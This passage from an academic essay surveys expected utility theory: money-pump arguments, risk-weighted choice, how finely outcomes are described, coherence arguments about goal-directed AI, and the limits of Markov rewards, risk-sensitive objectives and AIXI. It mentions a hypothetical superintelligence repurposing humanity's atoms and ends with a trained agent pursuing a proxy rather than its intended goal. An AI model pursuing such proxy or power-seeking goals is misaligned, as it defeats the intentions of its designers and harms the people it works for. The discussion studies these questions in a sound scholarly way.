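Thoma argues that the dynamic case against Frieda fails whether or not she is resolute. Thoma's target is *separability*, the idea that what happens in one state of the world should contribute to a prospect's value independently of what happens in the others. This idea underlies independence. We have to know Frieda's ends before we can criticize her means, so Thoma asks whether those ends include her attitudes to risky prospects or only her attitudes to outcomes.

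If Frieda's attitudes to prospects are among her ends, it matters which prospects count. If only the prospects still open to her count, she does nothing wrong by taking the million after the draw, since it is what she most wants among her remaining options. This supports Hammond's subtree premise but not the shape premise, because it gives her no reason to match the choice she would have made in advance. If the prospects she faced at the start count, including risks now past, she should gamble, which supports the shape premise and undermines the subtree premise. Hammond needs both premises, and Thoma finds no single account of Frieda's ends that justifies both. Counting both sets of attitudes among her ends would give her a conflict to manage, but wouldn't require her to change her preferences to remove it.

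Treating attitudes to prospects as ends also raises a wider problem, because it can permit violations of *state-wise dominance*. Nearly everyone accepts this principle, which requires an agent to prefer an act that turns out at least as well as another in every state and better in some. But someone might want certainty for its own sake, badly enough to choose a guaranteed result over a gamble that would turn out better whatever happened. If that desire is one of the person's ends, the choice isn't instrumentally irrational. In Thoma's other example, someone flips a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. They could add extra candy without giving anything up if the friend on the left wins, but decline because they want both friends to have equally good chances.

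If only attitudes to outcomes are ends, dominance is easy to defend. Paying the fee is then a real failure on Frieda's part, because she gets less money on every ticket than she could have had. But she can avoid the failure without changing her preferences. On this view, her preference for the certain million over the gamble is not an end she has to serve, so she may gamble against it and save the fee. She may also decline to pay the fee and then take the million.

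This step relies on what Thoma calls a *presumption of permissiveness*. Imagine that the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, likes them all equally, and can give up 40 of them for a coin toss that yields 100 or none. Thoma thinks either choice is compatible with instrumental rationality, because it isn't clear which one better serves a desire for cookies. Giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would be too extreme. Anyone who wants stricter limits has to argue for them, which the dynamic argument was supposed to do.

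An expected utility theorist might reply that the toss yields 50 cookies on average, which is more than 40, and that each cookie satisfies the same amount of desire. This justifies choosing the toss if an agent ought to maximize the *expected* satisfaction of its desires. But that is the rule in dispute, and the strength of the Cookie Monster's desires doesn't establish it.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defends Frieda without asking her to act against any preference. He argues that the free route to the gamble was never available to her, because she would take the million after the draw, so the fee bought something she couldn't otherwise have had. Thoma replies that the free route is unavailable only because Frieda insists on following her later preference, and that nothing requires her to insist if outcomes are her only ends.

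The best reply to Thoma draws on Gustafsson's account of money pumps. He grants that a victim's first choice can be sensible given its preferences, but criticizes the preferences themselves. On this view, the problem with Frieda's preferences is that she has to override them to avoid throwing money away, while an expected utility maximizer in the same decision tree can follow its own. This is a real advantage, and Thoma accepts a version of the point, since she allows that separable preferences are one good way to avoid such losses. But to establish that rationality requires expected utility maximization, one would have to show that acting against a preference over prospects is irrational in itself, even when it serves the agent's desires about outcomes at least as well.

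### Buchak's defense of risk-weighted choice

Buchak defends risk-weighted choice by treating prospects as means. As Thoma reports, Buchak holds that one prospect can be rationally preferable to another only if it is better in some state, so her rule respects state-wise dominance. Within that limit, agents may decide for themselves how to weigh a decent minimum against a chance of something excellent, and they need not want either for its own sake.

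The pumps challenge this position. A sophisticated courier that follows Buchak's rule will sometimes pay to avoid free information. In the tree where tickets 12 to 100 deliver B, the courier would pay to choose before hearing whether one of the other eleven tickets has come up, because the news would lead it to gamble. An expected utility maximizer would never do this in a tree with fixed probabilities, since it could ignore the news and choose as it would have without it.

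Gustafsson lists Buchak among those who answer that an agent can't be blamed for missing a sequence of choices it couldn't secure. On this view, the courier's later choice is an obstacle like any other, and it is sensible to pay to avoid it. Gustafsson replies that the obstacle exists only because of the structure of the agent's preferences. This is true of the courier, but it shows a defect only if a rational agent's attitude to risk must lead it to prefer the same option before and after part of the risk has passed. Buchak's rule doesn't meet that condition, which is very close to the independence axiom that the argument was meant to establish.

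## Whether the rule says anything if goals can be anything

A money pump works only if the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The Allais choices contradict the rule only if winning nothing is the same outcome in both. So whether an agent breaks the rule depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes (*outcome individuation*), which the rule does not specify.

If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, any behavior maximizes expected utility for some utility function, so we learn nothing about an agent from knowing it follows the rule. The rule forbids a lot of behavior when we describe outcomes coarsely, but then it doesn't cover agents that care how an outcome comes about.

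### Utilities made to fit the behavior

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to have cyclic preferences, and it has lost three pennies.

But perhaps the agent cares about *when* it has each item. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 from a banana at time 1, 1 from a carrot at time 2 and 1 from an apple at time 3. It gets nothing from any other holding and loses 0.01 for each penny it pays. Making all three trades is then worth 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout is worth only 1, so the agent was right to trade.

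Bales gives a general recipe for such cases, which is to assign positive utility to each act the agent performs and 0 to every alternative. With utilities assigned this way, even a van that drives in circles around the depot all night maximizes expected utility.

Bales raises the problem while assessing an argument that artificial general intelligence (AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to a human's) will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. He adds a premise, INFORMATIVENESS, that knowing this would help us make practically useful predictions about what such systems will do. He rejects the premise because the argument's conclusion is compatible with every possible action.

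An observer can also fit the behavior by choosing the agent's probabilities. Suppose we know that the courier's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0, and we see it take the shortcut at the flood. We can still say that it maximized expected utility if we assume it believed that the shortcut works more than 63 percent of the time. Bales therefore wants limits on an agent's probabilities too, for example that they roughly follow the evidence. In Tarsney's trees the probabilities are fixed, so only the utilities can vary.

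Tarsney's definition rules out some behavior because it fixes the set of outcomes in advance. If the set contains only A, B and C, the risk-weighted courier still breaks the rule. The problem arises when an observer picks the outcomes after watching the behavior. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that if the descriptions are so fine that no outcome occurs twice, an agent can't reveal a preference cycle through its choices. For example, once time 3 has passed, nobody can offer Bales's trader "an apple at time 3" again to test whether it still wants one.

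### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow distinguishes two kinds of decision, using terms adapted from Savage. In a *small-world* decision, at least one possible world could result from either of two acts, so its description leaves out which act the agent chose. In a *grand-world* decision, no world could result from more than one available act. The courier's original choice is a small-world decision, because both Wait and Go-Return can end in B.

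Gallow's Proposition 2 states that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make that act more rational than every alternative. Gallow uses two numbers, as in the proof of Proposition 1, but gives the higher one to every world in which the agent performs that act. The act is then certain to yield the higher number, and every alternative is certain to yield the lower one.

No utilities for A, B and C make Subcontract, the option of handing the parcel to another firm, better than every other strategy the courier has. But we can split each outcome in two, according to whether the courier's own van or the other firm carried the parcel. If the three outcomes involving the other firm have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, Subcontract has an expected utility of 1 and every other strategy has 0.

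Less extreme utilities can also make Subcontract worth more than Go-Return. The values 1, 0.7 and 0 can stay the same, with a bonus k added whenever the other firm carries the parcel, perhaps because the courier wants to spare its van. Subcontract is then worth 0.778 + k, which is more than the 0.889 for Go-Return if k is above 0.111.

The rule still makes testable predictions when outcomes are split this way. Suppose k is 0.12 and the other firm's chance of delivering today falls from 40 to 38 percent, while its chance of losing the parcel rises from 6 to 8 percent. The expected utility of subcontracting drops from 0.898 to 0.878, and the courier should go back to using its own van. An observer can check whether it does, because "delivered today by the other firm" is an outcome that can occur in many different decision trees. Even the extreme utilities yield the prediction that the courier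 would hire a firm that loses every parcel. The rule stops making testable predictions only when each outcome is defined so that it can occur on just one occasion.

Gallow thinks arguments about real AI systems should use grand-world decisions. Suppose Sia, the hypothetical superintelligence, most wants to calculate the digits of π, and could take a break to repurpose the atoms that make up humanity. A model that left out how she spent her time would rule out by assumption that she would rather keep calculating.

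Coarse descriptions can also make sensible people look irrational. In Machina's paradox, which Thoma discusses, someone prefers a trip to Venice to watching a movie about Venice, and prefers the movie to being bored at home. They have a 99 percent chance of winning the trip and must choose what they get if they lose. Many people would choose boredom, because the movie would remind them of what they had missed. If the only outcomes are the trip, the movie and boredom, this choice violates independence. The natural response is that watching the movie while disappointed is a different outcome from simply watching it.

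It is less clear that the Allais choices deserve the same treatment. Some people may want the guaranteed million because it is guaranteed, not because they fear disappointment. Thoma doubts that disappointment or regret can explain these choices, and cites an extended argument by Michael Weber.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Several philosophers have proposed rules for how finely to describe outcomes. Under James Joyce's rule, as Thoma reports it, a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the outcome without it. Joyce accepts that real agents have to use coarser descriptions, and holds that this is rational to the extent that they are justified in believing a full description would lead to the same choice. So a courier that slightly dislikes wasting fuel can ignore fuel on evenings when it wouldn't affect the decision.

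Joyce's rule handles the Venice case well, but it doesn't rule out the excuse for Bales's trader. If the trader strictly prefers an apple at time 3 to an apple at time 1, the rule requires us to treat the two as different outcomes.

Philip Pettit's rule is stricter. It treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, and caring about a quality can't simply mean having preferences among outcomes. So we would need some other evidence that the trader cares about time. Such evidence might exist for a program whose designers gave it a deadline. But anyone who thinks an agent's choices are the only facts about what it cares about can't use the rule.

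John Broome argues that the axioms need *rational requirements of indifference*, which forbid an agent to prefer one outcome to another when the difference between them can't justify a preference. If rationality requires the trader to be indifferent between an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3, its preferences form a cycle again, and the trades are a mistake. Broome also states this as a rule for describing outcomes, on which we may treat two outcomes as distinct only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other.

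This gives the rule content, but only by limiting what an agent may want. Parfit, for example, imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If the day of the week can't justify a preference, then the man is irrational because of his ends. A moderate Humean holds that reason requires consistent preferences but doesn't condemn any preference by itself. In his 1993 essay *Can a Humean Be Moderate?*, Broome argued that this position is unstable, because consistency doesn't constrain preferences unless some preferences are irrational in themselves.

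Broome's requirements might be modest. Few people would object to a rule against preferring one of two deliveries merely because its order number is odd. But a defender of the orthogonality thesis, who thinks an intelligent system could want only to count grains of sand, may also think a system could care about odd numbers. We could use Broome's requirements to judge whether such a system is rational, but not to predict what it would do.

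Another response is to put no limit on how fine the descriptions can be. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that this destroys part of the theory. In his example, the person torn between the army and the church may take either career when offered only those two. If an army post with an extra $500 becomes available, the ordinary army post is no longer worth considering, but the church still is. If preferring one thing to another means being ready to choose it instead, the person now prefers the church to the ordinary army post but didn't before, so no fixed utilities fit both situations.

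We could still assign utilities if we included the menu of options in each outcome's description, so that "the army, when a better army post is available" counts as a separate outcome. Wedgwood replies that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a domain in which the same outcomes can appear in every possible lottery, but an outcome that includes its menu can't appear on any other menu. Broome similarly points out that completeness can require a preference between "an orange" and "an apple when the alternative is a banana", a choice nobody could ever face.

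The objection is most serious for those who treat utilities as a summary of preferences, because the theorem is their reason for thinking such a summary exists. Someone who thinks utilities measure real desires doesn't need the theorem. Tarsney's definition also requires that the same outcome can occur in different trees.

### Coherence and goal-directed behavior

In AI safety, the triviality objection is best known from a 2018 forum essay by the researcher Rohin Shah. Shah argued against the idea that money pumps and similar arguments show that advanced AI will be *goal-directed*, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Shah reasoned that any history of behavior is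 coherent, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. He concluded that coherence doesn't imply goal-directedness, since some behavior is not goal-directed.

The argument is valid, but its first step relies on utilities for entire histories. Shah later accepted that the rule has content if we also know what a system would do in situations it never meets. He still maintained that, without assumptions about the world or the system's utilities, coherence gives no reason to expect dangerous AI.

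Grace replies that coherence arguments may reveal a pressure toward goal-directed behavior even if they don't logically guarantee it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, responded in the comments on Grace's post that this leaves the main problem unsolved. If every agent's behavior counts as maximizing expected utility, then maximizing expected utility can't distinguish goal-directed agents from others. We need to know what being a coherent maximizer would mean for a system in the real world before asking whether AI systems will become coherent maximizers.

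Bales answers by restricting the utility functions we may attribute to an AI system. If future systems are developed from current ones, research on current methods may show what kinds of utility function to expect. We might also expect simple utility functions, either because they are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favor simplicity.

The forum post *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* uses simplicity to test whether a system is goal-directed. A system counts as goal-directed if modeling it as maximizing a utility function allows a shorter program to predict its behavior. The original courier does well because three numbers are enough to predict its choices in every tree that ends in A, B or C. For Bales's trader, a list of time-stamped utilities is no shorter than a list of the trades.

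Simplicity can't be the only restriction, though. The simplest utility function gives everything the same value, so any behavior maximizes it. "Turn left as often as possible" is also a simple goal, but a van that always turns left isn't the kind of agent safety researchers have in mind.

Bales acknowledges that the restrictions also take away much of the argument's appeal, which was that it seemed to offer predictions from minimal assumptions. With the restrictions, the argument requires substantial knowledge of systems that don't yet exist. Bales considers whether that knowledge would be more useful than the expected utility model, and recommends that researchers use several models together. Ngo is more skeptical, and thinks an argument from coherence adds little if we are going to rely on empirical facts about which goals to expect.

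### Whether attitudes to lotteries are only about means

Even if we could settle how to describe outcomes, some philosophers would still deny that the rule is purely about means and ends. Hampton's *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994) distinguishes two views of the theory as an account of reason. David Gauthier thinks it puts into practice the idea that reason's only role is instrumental. Savage suggested a more formal interpretation, on which the theory describes reasoning without being about means and ends.

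Hampton argues against the instrumental interpretation on the grounds that the axioms constrain attitudes to lotteries directly. Suppose a courier wants to avoid gambling with other people's property. It ranks A, B and C as usual and isn't worried about feeling regret, but it dislikes a feature of the whole lottery that no single outcome has. Independence rules out many preferences of this kind. If avoiding such gambles is one of the courier's ends, then the axiom restricts which ends it can rationally have.

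A defender can reply that lotteries are never ends, because the courier always finishes with one outcome and a lottery is only a way of getting there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preferences, so anything the courier wants for its own sake belongs in the description of an outcome. A dislike of gambling must then become part of the outcomes, as in "delivered today, after a gamble". Describing outcomes in more detail protects the instrumental interpretation, but it brings back the problem of where to stop adding detail. It is also one side of the dilemma Thoma posed about whether Frieda's ends include her attitudes to prospects.

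Richard Pettigrew offers a more direct defense, which Thoma describes. Suppose utility measures everything an agent cares about. When the agent doesn't know how much utility an act will produce, it seems reasonable to rely on the agent's best estimate. Pettigrew uses a result from Bruno de Finetti to argue that the best estimate is the expected value, because other ways of weighting the possibilities give estimates that are further from the truth whatever happens.

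For example, suppose one ticket is worth 1 if the road is open and another is worth 1 if it is blocked. The chance of an open road is 0.7. Squaring the probabilities, as the risk-weighted courier does, gives the tickets values of 0.49 and 0.09. Expected value gives 0.70 and 0.30. We can measure the error in each pair by adding up the squared distances from the true values:

| | Error if open | Error if blocked |
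|---|---|---|
| Values of 0.49 and 0.09 | 0.268 | 1.068 |
| Values of 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 |

The expected values are closer to the truth in both cases. This is a good argument about estimates, but the risk-weighted courier can accept it. The courier can agree that 0.70 is the best estimate of what the first ticket will turn out to be worth and still pay only 0.49, because it cares about the spread of possible results as well as the average. To refute the courier, Pettigrew must also assume that an agent should be guided only by its best estimate of utility. That assumption is attractive if utility includes everything the agent cares about, but Hampton objects that some of what agents care about concerns the lottery as a whole.

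One can also define utility so that the rule is hard to deny. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, if an act's utility measures how strongly the agent desires to perform it, the rule requires only that the agent choose an act it desires at least as much as any other. The theory of utility, which links the desire for an act to desires for its possible results, is then the controversial part. The courier that dislikes gambling could accept the rule but reject this theory.

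In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton (1998) rejects the common Humean assumption that we can understand instrumental reasons without appealing to any objective authority. The requirement to take suitable means applies to an agent whether or not the agent wants to comply, so its authority doesn't seem to come from the agent's desires. This is a problem for Humeans who think all reasons depend on desire. Someone could agree with Hampton about the source of the requirement and still think that it allows any end.

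Wedgwood's criticism concerns the preferences that utilities are supposed to measure. He argues that ordinary thought offers no kind of preference that would make the Humean theory work:

- **Liking.** Someone may be both attracted to and repelled by the prospect of reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover. Mixed feelings of this kind are not irrational, but they don't produce a consistent ranking.
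- **Choosing.** As the example of the army and the church shows, a rational choice between two options can depend on what else is available.
- **Judging better.** Suppose someone is 51 percent confident that A is slightly better than B, and 49 percent confident that B is enormously better than A. They think it more likely than not that A is better, but they should choose B.

The last case suggests comparing the *expected goodness* of the options instead. Preferences defined this way satisfy transitivity and independence automatically. But Wedgwood points out that the ranking then rests on the agent's beliefs about what is good, which makes utility, as a measure of preference, redundant. He concludes that rational choices maximize a kind of expected value that doesn't depend on what the agent happens to prefer. This view keeps the rule's mathematics but gives up its neutrality about ends.

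Humeans can answer that a preference is an overall ranking that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. Daniel Hausman defends a view like this, although Wedgwood doubts that such a ranking differs from a judgment of value. Economists can answer more easily, by attributing whatever preferences best predict behavior. Wedgwood accepts that this may suit their purposes, but he is asking what makes real mental states rational. Tarsney's definition concerns only which strategies an agent follows, so it can still be useful for prediction even if Wedgwood is right. But Tarsney also presents expected utility maximization as an assumption about what it means to be instrumentally rational, and Wedgwood's argument is relevant to that assumption.

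### Preferences about one's own acts

At the end of his paper, Tarsney considers agents that have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He calls these preferences "non-consequentialist", with scare quotes because it isn't clear that they strictly are. If the description of an outcome can include the acts that led to it, an aversion to an act is also a preference among outcomes.

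Suppose the courier dislikes handing parcels to strangers. It could produce the same lottery as Subcontract by choosing at random among its own three strategies, and it strictly prefers to do that. No utilities for A, B and C can represent this preference, because each outcome has the same probability under both options. The rule is still compatible with any ranking of A, B and C, but this courier also cares about whether it hands parcels to strangers, which no such ranking captures.

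Adding the carrier to the outcomes solves that problem but makes many of the trees that Tarsney's definition covers impossible, because "delivered today by the other firm" can't be the end of a path on which the courier uses its own van. If we leave those trees out, we have fewer choices from which to determine the agent's utilities. Predictions also become weaker. Tarsney notes that if an agent's aversion to an action may be arbitrarily strong, there is no situation in which we can be certain that it will perform that action.

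The rule therefore doesn't favor any ranking of a given set of outcomes, but the choice of set limits which goals can be represented. A set containing only A, B and C can represent the goal of a courier that wants the parcel lost, but not the goal of one that wants to be the one who delivers it.

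## Expected reward in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical score called a *reward*. Its standard objective is a special case of expected utility maximization. Here, an outcome is a complete run of the system, and its utility is the total of the rewards received during that run. Rewards totaled this way can express many goals, but not all.

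Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the more general version, in which the final outcomes are complete *trajectories*, meaning everything that happens from the first step to the last. The agent may assign any utilities to these trajectories, whereas reinforcement learning restricts which utilities it can assign.

### States, returns and the Bellman equation

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, or strategy, therefore only has to specify an action for each state.

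Suppose the courier's van goes out every evening, indefinitely, and starts each evening either sound or damaged.

- **Sound**: driving *gently* earns a reward of 8 and leaves the van sound. Driving *hard* earns 10, but half the time it leaves the van damaged.
- **Damaged**: a *repair* earns nothing and makes the van sound by the next evening. *Limping* through the deliveries earns 2 and leaves the van damaged.

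The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts 90 percent as much as the same reward today. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a run never ends.

Write V(s) for the highest expected return the van can get starting from state s. The *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates these values to one another:

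V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of [r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(next state)].

If the van has only one evening left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. It drives hard if it is sound (10 against 8) and limps if it is damaged (2 against 0). With two evenings left, driving gently is worth 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, and driving hard is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 15.4. The van should now drive gently. Continuing in the same way gives these values:

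| Evenings left | Sound, gently | Sound, hard | Damaged, repair | Damaged, limp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 15.4 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| No last evening | 80 | 78.4 | 72 | 66.8 |

This is the backward calculation from the courier's decision tree. Each row uses the best values from the row above to evaluate one earlier choice, just as the courier replaced the flood with the value of turning back. But the table has only one entry per state, whereas a tree has a separate node for every possible history. A van that has been damaged and repaired four times faces the same future as a new one, so a single calculation covers both.

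With no last evening to work backward from, we look for values that satisfy the equation when the same values appear on both sides. If the van always drives gently, V(Sound) = 8 + 0.9 × V(Sound), so V(Sound) is 80, and a damaged van that gets repaired is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. The last row shows that no other action does better given these values. Starting with one evening and adding more approaches the same values. The best value in the Sound state falls short of 80 by 70, then 63, then 56.7, and the gap shrinks by a tenth with each added evening.

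Driving gently is the best policy when the discount factor γ is above 0.5, and driving hard is best when it is below. A lower γ gives later evenings less weight, which changes the utilities of complete runs. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, along with the rewards, and a van with a γ of 0.4 isn't worse at pursuing its ends than one with a higher γ.

Real systems usually don't have the transition probabilities, so they must learn from experience which actions lead to high returns. They may not observe the state either. In Levine's general version, the agent keeps a probability distribution over hidden states, updates it by Bayes's rule after each observation, and chooses its next action based on all its past observations and actions.

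### Goals that no such reward can express

According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes (quoted in Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

Some goals are hard to express as expected reward. Suppose a van alternates between a day shift and a night shift, and can use the motorway or the back roads on each. The operators don't mind which it uses, as long as it uses the same one on both shifts. They therefore accept two policies, "always motorway" and "always back roads", and reject the two that switch.

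If the reward depends only on the shift and the road, each policy's return is a day part plus a night part. The combined return of the two accepted policies includes each road once by day and once by night, and so does the combined return of the two rejected policies. The two totals are therefore equal, so the accepted policies can't both score higher than both of the rejected ones, whatever the rewards are. A utility function on complete runs can rank both accepted policies higher by giving 1 to every run that sticks to one road and 0 to the rest.

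Abel and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure systematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways a designer might specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward captures. They also gave efficient algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

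*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a simple counterexample of this type. Applied to the courier, it involves two policies that both wait at the depot, but one would turn back at a flood and the other would take the shortcut. A designer might want the first to rank above the second. No reward can produce this ranking, because neither policy ever reaches the flood and both collect the same rewards.

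That failure is less damaging to the reward hypothesis than the one with the two roads, because ordinary utilities can express the two-road task but rewards can't. In the waiting case, both policies produce the same lottery, so an expected utility maximizer has to treat them as equally good whatever its utilities are. The designer wants something that expected utility theory leaves out, but could get it by adding a small chance that the van starts the evening at the flood.

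*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also identifies what separates the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, applied to lotteries over runs, guarantee a utility function on runs. To get a discounted sum of rewards, Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any first step t and any two possible futures, F and G. With γ at 0.9, the agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

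- a 10/19 chance of t followed by F, and a 9/19 chance of going straight to G;
- a 10/19 chance of t followed by G, and a 9/19 chance of going straight to F.

If the utility of "t followed by F" is r + 0.9 × u(F), both lotteries are worth (10r + 9u(F) + 9u(G))/19, so anyone who maximizes a discounted sum satisfies the axiom. Under the axiom, the delay from the first step may shrink the difference between F and G by a fixed factor, but the first step can't otherwise change how they compare.

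The two-road courier violates this axiom. After a day on the motorway, a night on the motorway is better than a night on the back roads, but after a day on the back roads it is worse. The courier can still satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and pursue its goal perfectly well, so the axiom excludes its goal rather than any carelessness about means.

The problem is easy to fix by including the road used on the last shift in the state. The reward can then be 1 for staying on the same road and 0 for switching. The original states were enough to predict the van's future, since yesterday's road has no effect on today's traffic, but not to express what the operators wanted. Abel and colleagues take the environment's states as given, and their negative results depend heavily on that assumption.

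Taken to the limit, the repair removes the restriction. If the state records the full history and every run has a last step, a designer can give no reward until the last step and then give whatever reward makes the return equal to any chosen utility. This raises the same problem as describing outcomes too finely. No state occurs twice, so the table that replaced the tree becomes as big as the tree. The system also gets no feedback until the run is over.

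Another repair keeps the states and uses several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that characterizes it. In the example of the two roads, one total could lose a point for taking the motorway by day and a point for taking the back roads by night, while a second total does the reverse. Each rejected policy then loses two points per cycle on one of the totals, while each accepted policy loses only one point on each, so requiring both totals to stay above −2 selects only the accepted pair. But a system that must keep two totals above a threshold is no longer maximizing the expectation of one number.

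### Objectives that are sensitive to risk

An engineer who worries about rare disasters may not want an agent to maximize expected total reward. One option is to keep expected utility maximization but change the utility function, for example to the square root of total reward. A delivery agent with this utility function is cautious and still maximizes expected utility. Rewards on the original states generally can't express its goal, because the value of another delivery depends on how much reward the agent has already received. Adding the running total to the state solves this.

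Other risk-sensitive objectives are inconsistent with expected utility maximization. Suppose a system scores each gamble by its average payoff minus its variance. A coin toss for 10 or nothing has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20. Getting nothing for certain scores 0, so the system would turn down the coin toss even though accepting it could not leave the system worse off.

*Conditional value at risk* is more sensible. It averages only the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst half. Averaging the worst half is Buchak's rule with a risk function that stays at 0 up to a probability of 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. Conditional value at risk respects dominance, but it doesn't fit the Bellman equation. In the original delivery tree, with utilities of 1, 0.3 and 0, the worst half of Go-Shortcut averages 0.64 from the depot, against 0.562 for Go-Return and 0.3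 for Wait, so the courier plans to take the shortcut if it meets a flood. At the flood, the worst half of the shortcut is all lost parcels, worth 0, while turning back is worth 0.24. Folding back the tree therefore gives Go-Return, even though comparing complete strategies gives Go-Shortcut.

Levine describes another kind of departure, *active inference*, which comes from neuroscience. The agent's goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. It scores a policy partly by how likely the expected observations are under that distribution, and partly by how much they should reveal about the hidden state of the world. The first criterion alone amounts to expected utility maximization, with the logarithm of the goal probability as the utility. Under the second, the agent values information for its own sake, whereas an expected utility maximizer values it only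 because it leads to better choices.

The information term depends on the whole distribution of outcomes a policy produces, so it can favor randomizing. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two equally good depots, then reads the sign outside to see where it is. By Levine's formula, it gains one bit of information that it would not have gained by going straight to one of them. The formula therefore ranks tossing the coin above choosing either depot directly, whereas for an expected utility maximizer, randomizing is never better than choosing the best option.

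### AIXI and utilities over whole histories

*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized reinforcement learner that does not rely on the Markov assumption. It exchanges actions and percepts with an unknown environment. Its beliefs are a weighted mixture of all the environments in a very broad class of computer programs, and an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected return under this mixture. No computer could run it exactly, but it is useful as a definition of what a general-purpose reward maximizer would do.

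Wyeth and Hutter replace the return with a utility function on the entire history of actions and percepts, so the two-road goal is allowed and rewards become optional. They want a wide class of utility functions partly so that a user might specify the goal directly. They impose one condition, *continuity*, which roughly means that after a long enough history, later events can make only a tiny difference to the utility. Discounted returns satisfy this automatically, but a utility function that depends only on whether the parcel *ever* arrives, however late, does not.

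Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. In one of their examples without continuity, a system earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, with no discounting. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and each further step of waiting earns slightly more. But a system that waits forever earns nothing, so there is no optimal policy.

AIXI's beliefs pose a harder problem, because some of the programs in its mixture stop making predictions after a while, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. When a program stops, its share of the probability is not assigned to any next percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next or as the chance that the agent dies. Under the second interpretation, the agent needs a utility for each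 history that ends early.

Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral* for the ignorance reading. It is a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose the courier, with its original utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, gives delivery today (A) a probability of 0.5 and delivery tomorrow (B) 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. It is sure of getting at least C, which adds 0. Getting at least B has a weight of 0.8 and adds 0.8 × 0.7. Getting A has a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.5 × 0.3, because A is worth 0.3 more than B. The total is 0.71. Buchak's rule builds up its value in the same layers, but its weights come from an attitude to risk instead of a gap in the agent's beliefs.

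The courier would also get 0.71 by assigning all the missing probability to the loss of the parcel. Scaling up the known probabilities until they sum to 1 would give 0.8875 instead. For the beliefs Wyeth and Hutter consider, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility among the ordinary probability distributions that could fill in the missing probability, so the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

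For ordinary AIXI, interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance usually gives the same value. If the lowest possible reward is 0, dying and surviving with the worst possible luck both add nothing to the return, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the standard value. In their "perilous" environment, the lowest reward is 1. A safe action gives a reward of 1, while a dangerous one has a 50 percent chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives 2. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2 to the power t. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing the dangerous action has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance, the dangerous policy has a value of 4/3, higher than the safe one, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step.

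Whether the pessimistic agent maximizes expected utility again depends on what counts as an outcome. If only complete histories count, it doesn't, because it has no single probability distribution to take an expectation with. But Wyeth and Hutter show that it does if histories that break off also count, each with the utility of its worst possible continuation.

### Reward and the goals of a trained system

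AIXI maximizes expected reward by definition, but a neural network trained on rewards may not. Training strengthens whatever produced high scores, which doesn't guarantee that the network represents the reward, let alone that it has the reward as its utility function. Levine notes that trained agents often don't maximize expected reward, particularly in conditions unlike those in training. In a well-known experiment, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

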